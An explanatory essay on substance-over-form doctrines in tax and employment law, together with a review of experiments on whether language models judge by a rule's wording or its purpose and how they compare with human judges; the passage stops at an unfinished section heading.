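# Whether Language Models Can Apply Substance-Over-Form Judgments

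## What substance-over-form doctrines ask a judge to decide

Substance over form is the principle that a court should decide a legal question by what an arrangement does, regardless of its label or the formal steps its makers took. It matters most in tax law, where people have a financial incentive to arrange their affairs to fit the wording of the rules. American courts have several overlapping versions of the principle, including the economic substance and step-transaction doctrines. Other countries have written a similar idea into statute as a general anti-avoidance rule. Courts also reason in much the same way about employment contracts.

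These are all anti-abuse standards, broadly worded tests under which a court denies a benefit to an arrangement that satisfies a rule's text but defeats its purpose. Legislatures accept the vagueness because they cannot foresee every scheme. A 2010 congressional report, quoted in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), justified having such standards on the ground that rules alone cannot prescribe the right result for every transaction someone might devise. People usually use "loophole" to mean a course of action that a rule's text permits but its purpose does not.

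A language model that reliably judged such cases could help tax authorities find abusive schemes and help advisers design better ones. Both uses depend on what the judgment involves, and the clearest example is still the case that started the American doctrine.

### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation. United held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities, and Gregory wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. United could have given her the shares directly as a dividend, but she would then have owed income tax on their whole value.

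She took a longer route, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). On September 18 she had Averill Corporation formed in Delaware. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own stock to Gregory. On September 24 Averill dissolved and distributed its only assets, the Monitor shares, to her. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33. Averill did no other business, and nobody had intended it to.

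Gregory reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which was the sale price less the $57,325.45 of cost she had apportioned to the shares. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue ignored Averill and taxed her as though United had paid her the full sale price as a dividend. Both sides accepted that this produced a much larger tax.

Gregory had a good argument from the text. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder who received stock under "a plan of reorganization" recognized no taxable gain at that point. The Act defined a reorganization to include a transfer by one corporation of all or part of its assets to another, so long as the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only stockholder, controlled Averill immediately afterwards. The transfer met every element of the definition,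 so on her account the Averill stock reached her tax-free and only the later gain on the Monitor shares was taxable. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, agreed with her.

The federal appeals court reversed the Board, and the Supreme Court sided with the appeals court. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, decided the case on what Gregory had done rather than on her motive. Taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by lawful means, he wrote, and her wish to save tax would have made no difference if the reorganization had been real. The question was whether what she did "was the thing which the statute intended". Sutherland took the phrase about a plan of reorganization to mean the reorganization of a corporate business, and this transfer had no relation to the business of either company. He granted that Averill was a valid corporation but found that its only function was to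 carry a parcel of shares from United to Gregory. He called the whole undertaking "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

Judges still disagree about the reasoning in *Gregory*. The majority in *Liberty Global* cited it as a case in which the Court disregarded a reorganization that complied with the terms of the tax code. Judge Eid, dissenting, read it as a case about the meaning of a word. Congress had made the tax relief depend on a "reorganization", a term with economic content, and Gregory's transaction was not one. A court can set aside literal compliance wherever it finds a benefit that Congress did not intend under the first reading, but only where the statute itself uses a word that points to economic reality under Eid's.

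### The codified test and the dispute over its reach

For 75 years the economic substance doctrine was entirely judge-made, and the appeals courts differed in how they applied it. Judge Jones (2025), in *Patel v. Commissioner*, traced the split. Courts generally looked at whether a transaction had economic effects beyond its tax benefits and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose apart from tax. Some courts respected a transaction only if it had both. Others required only one, and a third group treated the two as factors in a looser inquiry.

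Congress chose the strictest version in 2010, in section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. A transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test, and each part leaves federal income tax effects out of account:

- (A) the transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way; and
- (B) the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

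Gregory's use of Averill would fail both parts of the test. It left her in the same economic position as a plain dividend would have, and she had no reason for it other than saving tax. A taxpayer who fails the test today loses the tax benefit and usually owes a penalty as well.

The test applies, though, only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Congress did not define relevance but told courts to decide it as if the section had never been enacted. That instruction offers limited guidance because, as Eid pointed out, no court before 2010 had used the word in connection with the doctrine. The IRS has seldom invoked the doctrine since then, so the question stayed largely unanswered for fifteen years.

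Three recent decisions took different approaches to the economic substance doctrine. In November 2025, the Tax Court held in *Patel* that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from its two-part test, and answered that question by looking at the kinds of transaction to which courts had previously applied the doctrine. Judge Weiler (2026) then applied the older common-law doctrine to a deduction of more than $700 million in *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner*. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that the opinion contained no limiting principle or reference to *Patel*. In April 2026, a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit held in *Liberty Global* that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the Code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend.

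In August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global*, though three of its twelve judges voted to rehear it. Courts therefore give different answers to a threshold question in the leading American statute. Anyone who scores a model's answers against decided cases has to account for this, because on some facts the answer counted as correct depends on where the taxpayer would sue.

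### Deciding which steps belong together

To apply the two-part test, a judge has to decide where the transaction begins and ends. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court may treat formally separate steps as one when they belong together. In the Tax Court's usual illustration, reproduced in The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine*, a taxpayer wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the direct path would cost more tax. The court may disregard the stops or rearrange them. Courts use three tests to decide when to apply the doctrine. The Supreme Court did not apply them by name in *Gregory*, but the facts of that case show how they differ.

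Under the **end result test**, as described in Golding Lawyers' *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained*, a court collapses the steps if the taxpayer planned them together from the start to reach one final outcome. Gregory's steps easily meet this test. She formed Averill to get the Monitor shares for herself, and the Court found that she was carrying out a preconceived plan. The collapsed steps amount to a transfer of shares from United to its stockholder, which is a dividend.

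The **mutual interdependence test** depends less on what the taxpayer intended. As Tax Notes describes it, a court decides from the objective facts whether the legal relations created by one step would have been fruitless without the rest of the series. Averill's ownership of the Monitor shares would have been, because the company had no business to conduct with them and Gregory could not sell them on her own account until Averill had dissolved. The facts therefore meet this test too. They might not have if Averill had kept the shares for two years, collected dividends and invested the proceeds, because its ownership would then have had some purpose apart from the later steps.

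The **binding commitment test** is the narrowest. A court joins the steps only if the taxpayer was already under a binding commitment to take the later step when taking the first. Nothing in the *Gregory* opinion suggests such a commitment. Gregory controlled every company involved and could have stopped after any step, so under this test the steps probably stay separate and she keeps her tax saving. The test is easy to avoid because a person who controls both sides of a deal rarely needs a contract to ensure the next step happens. The Tax Adviser reports that courts have seldom used it.

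In *True v. United States*, Judge Brorby (1999) described a more intricate example, involving a Wyoming family's purchases of ranches. When the family wanted a new ranch, its oil company bought the land and swapped it, tax-free, for oil and gas leases belonging to a second family company. That company distributed the land to the family members, who contributed it to their ranching partnership. The partnership got the ranch, as the family had intended from the start, and the purchase price became attached to the oil leases. The price of land can't be depreciated, but the first company could deduct the cost of the leases. The IRS treated the partnership as having bought the land directly, and the trial court agreed. A reader who took the steps one at a time would probably approve them all.

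*Liberty Global* posed the same difficulty. The 2017 tax law lets an American company deduct certain dividends from its foreign subsidiaries, and pairs that deduction with a tax on foreign earnings as they arise. Liberty Global's advisers noticed that the paired tax applied only if an American shareholder still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year. Over four days in December 2018, the company rearranged the debt, stock and legal form of entities inside a Belgian group it controlled, which created about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. An affiliate then sold the group to Liberty Global's British parent before the year ended. The law treated the gain on the sale as a dividend up to the amount of those paper earnings, so the company claimed a deduction for the entire $2.4 billion gain and reported none of the paired tax.

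Liberty Global admitted that the first three of its four steps failed both parts of the statutory test. It argued that the doctrine did not reach them because they were ordinary acts, such as organizing a corporation or choosing how to classify an entity. The Tenth Circuit majority treated the whole series as one transaction, relying on section 7701(o), under which a transaction "includes a series of transactions". It also reasoned that if one ordinary step could protect the whole series, advisers would put one into every scheme. Eid objected that looking past the individual provisions to the overall result gives the government "a blank check" to attack whatever it dislikes.

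Both worries seem reasonable, and the case does little to settle them. Liberty Global did not argue on appeal that Congress had intended the result, so the majority did not have to decide a case where the rule's purpose was in doubt.

Deciding whether to treat several steps as one transaction is separate from deciding whether a transaction has economic substance, though the same facts often bear on both. A court can join two steps that each have economic substance, or find that a single step has none. According to Justia's summary of *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a judgment because the trial court had merged the two tests into one.

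### Shams, general anti-avoidance rules and employment

A sham is an arrangement that did not happen as described, or that had no real effect beyond the legal benefit sought. The two kinds call for different evidence. An invoice for work that nobody did is a sham of the first kind, and an investigator exposes it by finding out what happened. Gregory's reorganization was a sham of the second kind. Every document was accurate, Averill existed, and the shares moved when she said they did.

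*Patel* has elements of both. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies, and his medical businesses deducted the premiums they paid to them, just over $4.5 million across four years. The businesses also kept buying commercial cover for many of the same risks, for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Much of the premium money went to a reinsurance pool and returned to Patel's insurers in less than a year. His assistant wrote to ask for the maximum amount the businesses could pay in. The policies existed and the money moved, but the Tax Court found that the arrangement was not insurance for tax purposes, and then that it lacked economic substance.

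A general anti-avoidance rule is a statute that lets a tax authority cancel the tax advantage from any abusive arrangement involving the taxes it covers, even if no specific provision targets that arrangement. The United Kingdom enacted one in the Finance Act 2013. It applies to abusive arrangements if obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions.

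British lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree, and if so the taxpayer wins. The Act lists circumstances to consider, including whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the aim is to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Following an established practice that the tax authority had accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

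American law has no statute of quite this kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) complains that *Liberty Global*, *Patel* and *Otay* have stretched section 7701(o) until it begins to resemble one. The firm advises taxpayers who would prefer a narrower reading, but its description fits *Liberty Global* reasonably well and *Patel* less well, since the Tax Court in *Patel* insisted on a separate threshold.

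Outside tax, the most familiar example is employment status. In *Autoclenz v Belcher*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, men who cleaned cars had signed contracts describing them as self-employed subcontractors. The contracts allowed them to send a substitute and did not oblige either side to offer or accept work. In practice, the company expected them to turn up and do the work themselves. The court held that the written terms did not reflect the true agreement, and that the men were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. It took account of bargaining power, since people who need work will sign the terms a company gives them. Bargaining power had no real role in *Gregory*, where the taxpayer wrote both sides of every document.

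### Why a tax motive is not enough

A detector that condemned every arrangement whose purpose is to save tax would be easy to build and would catch Gregory, the Patels and Liberty Global, but it would also wrongly condemn many ordinary arrangements. The appeals court in *Gregory* ruled against her while insisting that anyone "may so arrange his affairs that his taxes shall be as low as possible", a passage that the law firm Klehr's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) reprints. An explanatory text from the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* also starts from the principle that taxpayers may generally plan their transactions in reliance on the rules.

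Congress sometimes offers tax savings to encourage investments that people would not otherwise make, as it does with clean energy credits. A court that demanded a non-tax reason for each of these investments would defeat the law it was applying. Other tax-motivated choices are lawful because Congress or the Treasury left them open. Eid's dissent gives the examples of a company choosing between debt and equity financing, or electing how the tax system classifies an entity, which companies may often do solely for tax reasons. The law firm Proskauer's *How Relevant Is It?* (2025) cites a 2010 explanation by the staff of a congressional tax committee that placed several such "basic business transactions" outside the doctrine.

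Two of Eid's cases are harder and make better tests. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings institution swapped mortgages that had lost value for nearly equivalent ones. The swap was designed to produce a tax loss and barely changed the institution's economic position. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction because the loss was real and the taxpayer had only chosen when to recognize it. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), a family used an export-company structure to move money into tax-favoured retirement accounts. The Sixth Circuit allowed this too, reasoning that Congress had designed both the structure and the accounts to have form and no substance.

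The motive in both cases was the same as Gregory's. A model that has learned to associate tax motives, odd structures and related companies with abuse will tend to get both wrong. The *Liberty Global* majority did not dispute *Summa Holdings*, and agreed that Congress can grant a benefit to economically meaningless behaviour if it does so explicitly. But it found no sign that Congress had done so for Liberty Global.

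### Four component judgments

A substance-over-form decision combines at least four judgments, and a person or a model can be good at one and poor at another.

1. **Finding the facts behind the labels.** Somebody has to notice that Averill did no business, or that Patel's premiums came back to him. In real disputes this means reading emails, bank records and contracts that the parties may have written with a future audit in mind.
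2. **Finding the rule's purpose.** Sutherland had to work out what Congress wanted from the relief for reorganizations. The evidence may be a statute's structure or its history, and sometimes it is thin.
3. **Joining related steps.** The three step-transaction tests are tools for this, and as *Gregory* shows, they can disagree about the same six days.
4. **Deciding whether the mismatch is abusive.** Some gaps between text and purpose are a legislature's own choice or its own mistake to repair. *Gregory* and *Cottage Savings* fall on opposite sides of this line.

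The division is somewhat artificial, because each judgment depends on the others. Whether Liberty Global's steps look abusive depends heavily on whether one has already treated them as a single transaction, and nobody can tell which facts matter without some idea of what the rule is for. The division is still useful for interpreting experiments. A researcher who tells a model that a company "had no business purpose" has already made the first judgment for it, so the model's success is no evidence that it could have found that fact in a large set of documents. Similarly, a question that states the rule's purpose makes the second judgment for the model.

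A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Recall is the share of abusive cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 arrangements are abusive, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 innocent ones. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abusive case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking.

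## Experiments that set a rule's wording against its purpose

Psychologists test whether people judge by a rule's words or by its purpose using short stories, called vignettes, in which the two conflict. They ask participants whether the person in the story broke the rule. Researchers have now given the same vignettes to language models. The rules concern restaurants, parks and shoes, but the conflict resembles the one in *Gregory*, where a transfer met every element of a definition without serving the definition's purpose.

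### The four-cell design

Each vignette gives a rule and the reason for it. The person in the story either breaks the text or obeys it, and either defeats the purpose or respects it, which makes four cases. In one version, a restaurant's management posts a notice that dogs are forbidden, in order to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. Four people then come in:

| | Defeats the purpose | Respects the purpose |
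|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the text** | Vicky, with her noisy dog | Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog |
| **Obeys the text** | Paula, with a squawking parrot | Josh, taking a friend to lunch |

Participants rate how much they agree that each person broke the rule. Vicky and Josh are easy cases because the rule's text and purpose lead to the same answer. Louis violates only the text and Paula defeats only the purpose, so the ratings for them show how much weight participants give to each.

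Paula's case is the closest to circumvention, because the rule's text permits what she does but its purpose does not. Louis's case is the opposite, since the rule covers more than it should. A participant who excuses Louis is willing to narrow a rule to fit its purpose, but applying an anti-abuse standard also requires being willing to extend one. Someone could easily be willing to narrow a rule but not to extend it, particularly as exceptions for service dogs are more familiar than extensions to cover parrots.

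People themselves are divided about cases like Paula's. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) tested eight such rules on 359 online participants, who answered yes or no when asked whether a person had violated the rule. Some had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait fifteen seconds and write a short explanation. When the person had defeated only the rule's purpose, 43% of the hurried group and 26% of the delayed group said the rule was violated. When the person had broken only the text, 52% of the hurried group and 67% of the delayed group said so. The researchers suggest that people have a quick moral reaction to what happened and partly suppress it on reflection. However, the delayed group also saw the story again and had to justify their answers, so waiting may not account for the whole difference.

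### Earlier tests on models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published psychology studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 as the participants. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. Even when a model's answers correlated highly with people's, the model tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because its answers varied less from one run to the next.

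*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans and Large Language Models* (Murthy et al., 2023) found that many models of the time, like people, rated exploiting a loophole as less serious than open disobedience, but few could invent loopholes. A follow-up, *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), tested newer systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ambiguous instructions. In one task, the researchers counted giving away a single object as exploiting a loophole and giving away more as compliance.

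All the vignette studies before 2025 used materials that were on the open web, and language models learn from text collected there. A model might therefore have reproduced published answers, or the pattern in them, from memory without being able to judge a new case.

### New vignettes, changed prompts and reversed scales

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tried to rule out this explanation in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models*. The current version, revised in August 2026, covers five experiments and 13 models.

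For the first experiment, Study 1A, the researchers wrote new vignettes to match the published ones and gave them to models that had finished training before the new vignettes existed. The vignettes involved four rules, which banned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Each participant rated four cases per rule, 16 in total, on a seven-point scale. The researchers recruited 115 people who passed their checks and ran each of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) 240 times. Half of each group saw the old vignettes and half saw the new ones.

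Text and purpose both influenced every model's ratings, in the old and new vignettes. People relied on the text slightly less in the new set, although the researchers had predicted no difference. Violating the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old set and 2.78 in the new. All four models also relied less on the text in the new set and more on purpose. Violating the text raised their ratings by 3.4 to 4.2 points in the old set and 2.6 to 3.6 in the new.

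A model that had only stored the published answers could not have reproduced a difference that nobody had yet observed, so the result is good evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. It is weaker evidence against a looser form, because the new vignettes closely resemble the old ones. For example, a parrot replaces a monkey, and a service dog replaces a guide dog. The kind of problem was also very familiar. The ban on vehicles in the park has been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958, and the training text of any large model probably contains many discussions of it.

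Study 1B tested whether the results depended on incidental features of the set-up. The researchers switched to four newer and cheaper models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), reasoning that courts and agencies are more likely to use such models at scale. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) and reversed the rating scale in half the runs, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Both changes affected the ratings, but text and purpose still influenced them throughout, with text counting roughly twice as much as purpose. Harder legal questions have proved more sensitive to wording, so this stability may not carry over to them.

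The researchers stopped any run in which a model failed to give a valid answer to an attention check, and discarded answers they could not read as a single rating. This left Gemini 3 Flash with 18,714 usable ratings out of a possible 30,560. Some of the losses may reflect trouble with formatting more than poor judgment, since half the prompts gave no formatting instructions.

Nunes and colleagues then compared the models' average ratings with those of the human participants. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. Across all combinations of model, prompt, scale and vignette set, the lowest correlation was 0.775 and the median was about 0.91.

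These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two of the four cases are easy and people give a lot of weight to a rule's text anyway. A respondent who ignored purpose completely and said yes whenever someone broke the text would clear Josh and Paula and condemn Louis and Vicky. In the corresponding four kinds of case, the delayed participants in Flanagan and colleagues' experiment said yes 6%, 26%, 67% and 96% of the time. The purely literal answers correlate with those percentages at about 0.93, and with the hurried group's at about 0.78.

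These numbers are not directly comparable with those from Study 1B because the two experiments used different scales and averaged over different sets of rules. The models in Study 1B were also not pure literalists, since purpose had a clear effect on their ratings. But a correlation of 0.91 with human judgment does not show whether a model handles purpose-only cases like the parrot well, so the answers about those cases need to be examined separately.

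### Time pressure and reasoning effort

Study 2A comes closest to supplying them. Nunes and colleagues gave the four models from Study 1A the published time-pressure experiment. After each vignette, they reminded the model either that it had only four seconds to answer or that it had to reflect for fifteen. The reminder could not change how long a model worked, because each answer was a single number and took the same computation either way. They reasoned that a model repeating what it had read would copy the human pattern, while a model that understood rules would ignore the reminder.

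GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did not. The table shows how often the models answered that the person had broken the rule, with the earlier human results for comparison.

| | Breaks only the text, hurried | Breaks only the text, delayed | Defeats only the purpose, hurried | Defeats only the purpose, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 67% | 43% | 26% |
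| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% | 18% | 24% |

When told to reflect, both models became stricter about text, as people did. People's rate of purpose-only violations also fell, but neither model's did, and Claude's rose slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation overall, which seems fair, although the models did reproduce part of the human pattern.

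The differences between the models matter more for detecting circumvention than the effect of the reminder does. Gemini called about half of the cases that broke only the rule's purpose violations, while Claude called only about a fifth of them violations. Claude also judged nearly everyone who broke the text harmlessly to be in violation. Two models that both respond to text and purpose can therefore disagree widely about the cases that most resemble a loophole. Both models date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems.

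Study 2B repeated the experiment on the four cheaper models with varied prompts and scales. This time the reminder changed all four models' answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, and the researchers acknowledge that this raises concerns about memorisation. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to reflect, whereas people give it less. Correlations with human answers ranged from 0.56 to 0.94, with a median of 0.776. The reminder had an effect under only some of the prompts, while text and purpose mattered under all of them.

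Study 3 varied the models' reasoning effort. Reasoning models produce intermediate text before answering, and users can set the effort to low, medium or high. The researchers dropped the reminders and ran five models released by early July 2026 at each setting: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The rule's text and purpose influenced all five. Effort made no significant difference to three of them. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 relied on the rule's text somewhat less as its effort rose, whereas people rely on it more when they have to wait.

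Nunes and colleagues interpret the general stability as a sign of fluency, since a person who has mastered the concept of a rule applies it without working through a chain of inferences. The stability may also simply reflect the vignettes, which are a few sentences long and contain everything relevant, so there is little for extra reasoning to work out. There would be more to work out in a dispute like *Patel*, which involved a reinsurance pool and years of premium payments.

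In a footnote to Study 3, the researchers report reading a small sample of reasoning texts. The reasoning tended to rest on the rule's wording even when the person had defeated only its purpose, and few texts mentioned the purpose. With so small a sample, this is only a hint that reading a model's stated reasons may be an unreliable way to check its judgment.

### The argument for conceptual competence

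Nunes and colleagues conclude from these results that at least some models have real competence with the concept of a rule. They argue that someone who understands a concept should respond to differences that matter, even in new cases, and ignore those that don't. The models responded to text and purpose in vignettes they could not have seen, and mostly kept doing so when the prompt, the scale or the reasoning effort changed. The researchers add that legal scholars have doubted whether machines could notice relevant features that nobody had listed for them beforehand, and suggest that this doubt may be out of date.

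The first part is persuasive, because a program that only matched facts against a rule's words would not produce these results. But it is hard to know which differences should matter. The researchers counted it as competence when the models, like people, relied less on text in the new vignettes, and also when GPT-4o and Llama, unlike people, did not respond to time pressure. These verdicts are consistent if whatever differed between the old and new vignettes was relevant and time pressure was not. Time pressure is plainly irrelevant to whether Paula broke a rule, but nobody has identified how the vignettes differed, so nobody can say whether a competent judge should have responded to that difference.

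Even if we accept the conclusion, it covers only a small part of what a substance-over-form decision requires. Most of the first two of the four component judgments are already made in the vignettes, which state the rule's purpose outright and describe the facts in words that nearly settle whether that purpose is at stake, such as a "noisy" or "well behaved" dog. There are also no separate steps to join, so the model only has to make a version of the fourth judgment, deciding what to do about an obvious mismatch between the rule's wording and its purpose.

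Nobody in the stories is hiding anything either. Paula walks in with a parrot, and as far as the reader knows she likes its company. To resemble Gregory, she would have to arrange the facts to fit the rule. If the restaurant admitted service dogs, for instance, she might buy a service vest for a noisy terrier that had never assisted anyone. The model would then have to work out from the terrier's history that it was not a service dog, and it might have to rely on documents Paula had prepared.

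Research on moral judgment suggests that presenting the relevant facts cleanly can help models a good deal. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had people compare answers to moral vignettes written by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with answers written by members of the public. On published vignettes, which present the relevant facts cleanly, every model identified what mattered at least as well as the public. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The subject was ethics and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not transfer directly to tax. It still means that success on clean vignettes is a poor guide to performance on a file that contains many irrelevant facts.

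### Lay judgment as a yardstick

The experiments measure models against ordinary people, who are not applying legal doctrine. Kilov and colleagues compare the problem to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object that evaluations of moral competence focus too much on whether models match human judgments.

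The human judgments used as a benchmark here differ from legal reasoning in at least one way. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland rules with either decent or wicked purposes. For example, a parliament bans firearms near wild boar, either to protect an endangered species or to suppress an indigenous community's rite of passage. When someone obeyed the text but defeated a decent purpose, the students' average agreement that the person had broken the rule was 3.96 out of 7. When the purpose was wicked, the average was 2.30, little above the 1.83 for someone who had violated neither the text nor the purpose. The students were enforcing purposes they approved of, whereas a court has to work out what Congress wanted from a tax provision whether or not it admires the policy. A model that had learned the students' habit could therefore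 misapply an unpopular tax provision.

People also give less weight to a rule's purpose when it is hard to guess. In another experiment by the same researchers, a headmaster bans phones in the classroom and Jill texts her friends on a new Apple Watch. Some participants read that the ban was meant to keep students attentive, and others that it was meant to reduce envy over accessories. Across five rules, participants judged cases that violated only the purpose more harshly than cases that violated only the text when the purpose was easy to infer, and less harshly when it was obscure. It made no difference whether Jill knew the purpose. Many tax provisions have purposes that a lay reader could not infer from the text, so lay people are likely to be most literal about the provisions whose purposes are hardest to work out.

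A model that clears Paula has not necessarily made a mistake. A lawyer might well clear her too, since a notice about dogs gives no warning to the owner of a parrot. The vignettes also contain nothing like the economic substance doctrine, which backs up the individual provisions of American tax law. If a model rarely finds a violation when only the purpose is breached, it may be unable to identify the purpose, or it may identify the purpose but treat only the text as binding. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding a second notice that lets the management turn away anyone who defeats the point of a posted rule. A model that still admitted the parrot would be failing to apply something close to an anti-abuse standard. The comparison is worth running because models have often leaned towards formalism in court-like tasks.

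Each model's repeated answers varied much less than the answers of different people. Nunes and colleagues tried to correct for this by tuning each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. In Study 1A, the average spread of each model's answers was still no more than about two-thirds of the human figure, and some vignettes received the same rating every time.

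This hardly matters for predicting an average verdict, but it matters more under the British double reasonableness test. An official who ran a model a hundred times and got the same answer each time would have learned very little about whether reasonable people differ.

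## Experiments that put language models in the role of judge

Other researchers have given models briefs, a statute and earlier decisions, asked them to decide whole cases, and compared their decisions with those of real judges. The models followed the stated law more closely than the judges did. That could help or hurt in a case like *Gregory*, depending on what a model treats as the law.

### The war-crimes appeal

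The human results in the first comparison are almost a decade older than the model results. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international criminal tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood issue of law. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether a weak precedent favoured the defence or the prosecution. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors who answered a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

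In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same case. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not the defendant's character, the reverse of the judges' decisions.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the students. The researchers then tried to make it behave more like the judges, which they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited. In one prompt they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally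 irrelevant.

Posner and Saran see this as a weakness. They argue that because GPT-4o performed nearly the same as students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are also better judges than them (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025). The inference is shaky, because professionals can be better judges overall without being better on this point. A large gap in rulings that depends on how a file portrays the defendant is not obviously a sign of good judgment. The sympathy effect also did not appear in a later experiment with 61 federal judges. The judges' indifference to precedent has held up better, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) found no precedent effect among 299 judges from seven countries.

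Ignoring sympathy is mostly an advantage in anti-abuse work, because the economic substance test is the same for an eye surgeon as for a multinational company. But some facts that sound like appeals to sympathy are legally relevant. In *Autoclenz*, the car cleaners' weak bargaining position helped show that the self-employed label in their contracts was false. A model that dismissed that fact as a plea for sympathy would miss relevant evidence.

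### A choice-of-law case under a rule and a standard

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used that 61-judge experiment as its human baseline. In that experiment, reported in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), the judges decided which state's law governed a fictitious car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the driver and the injured person both came from the other state. Some judges sat in an imagined Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, which has an open-ended standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

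The table shows how often each decided as the law required.

| | Rule (Wyoming) | Standard (South Dakota) |
|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | about 77% | less than 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Posner and Saran followed Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error. They acknowledge that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The gap in the right-hand column is therefore harder to interpret than the gap in the left.

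In a summary that Lutzi posted in 2023, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. One could call that formalism, since they preferred a precise rule to a vague one, but they also failed to apply the governing law. GPT-5 applied the vague test when it was the law. Posner and Saran call GPT-5 a formalist, but in its case the word means that it followed the governing law, whether that law was precise or open-ended.

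### The official story of judging

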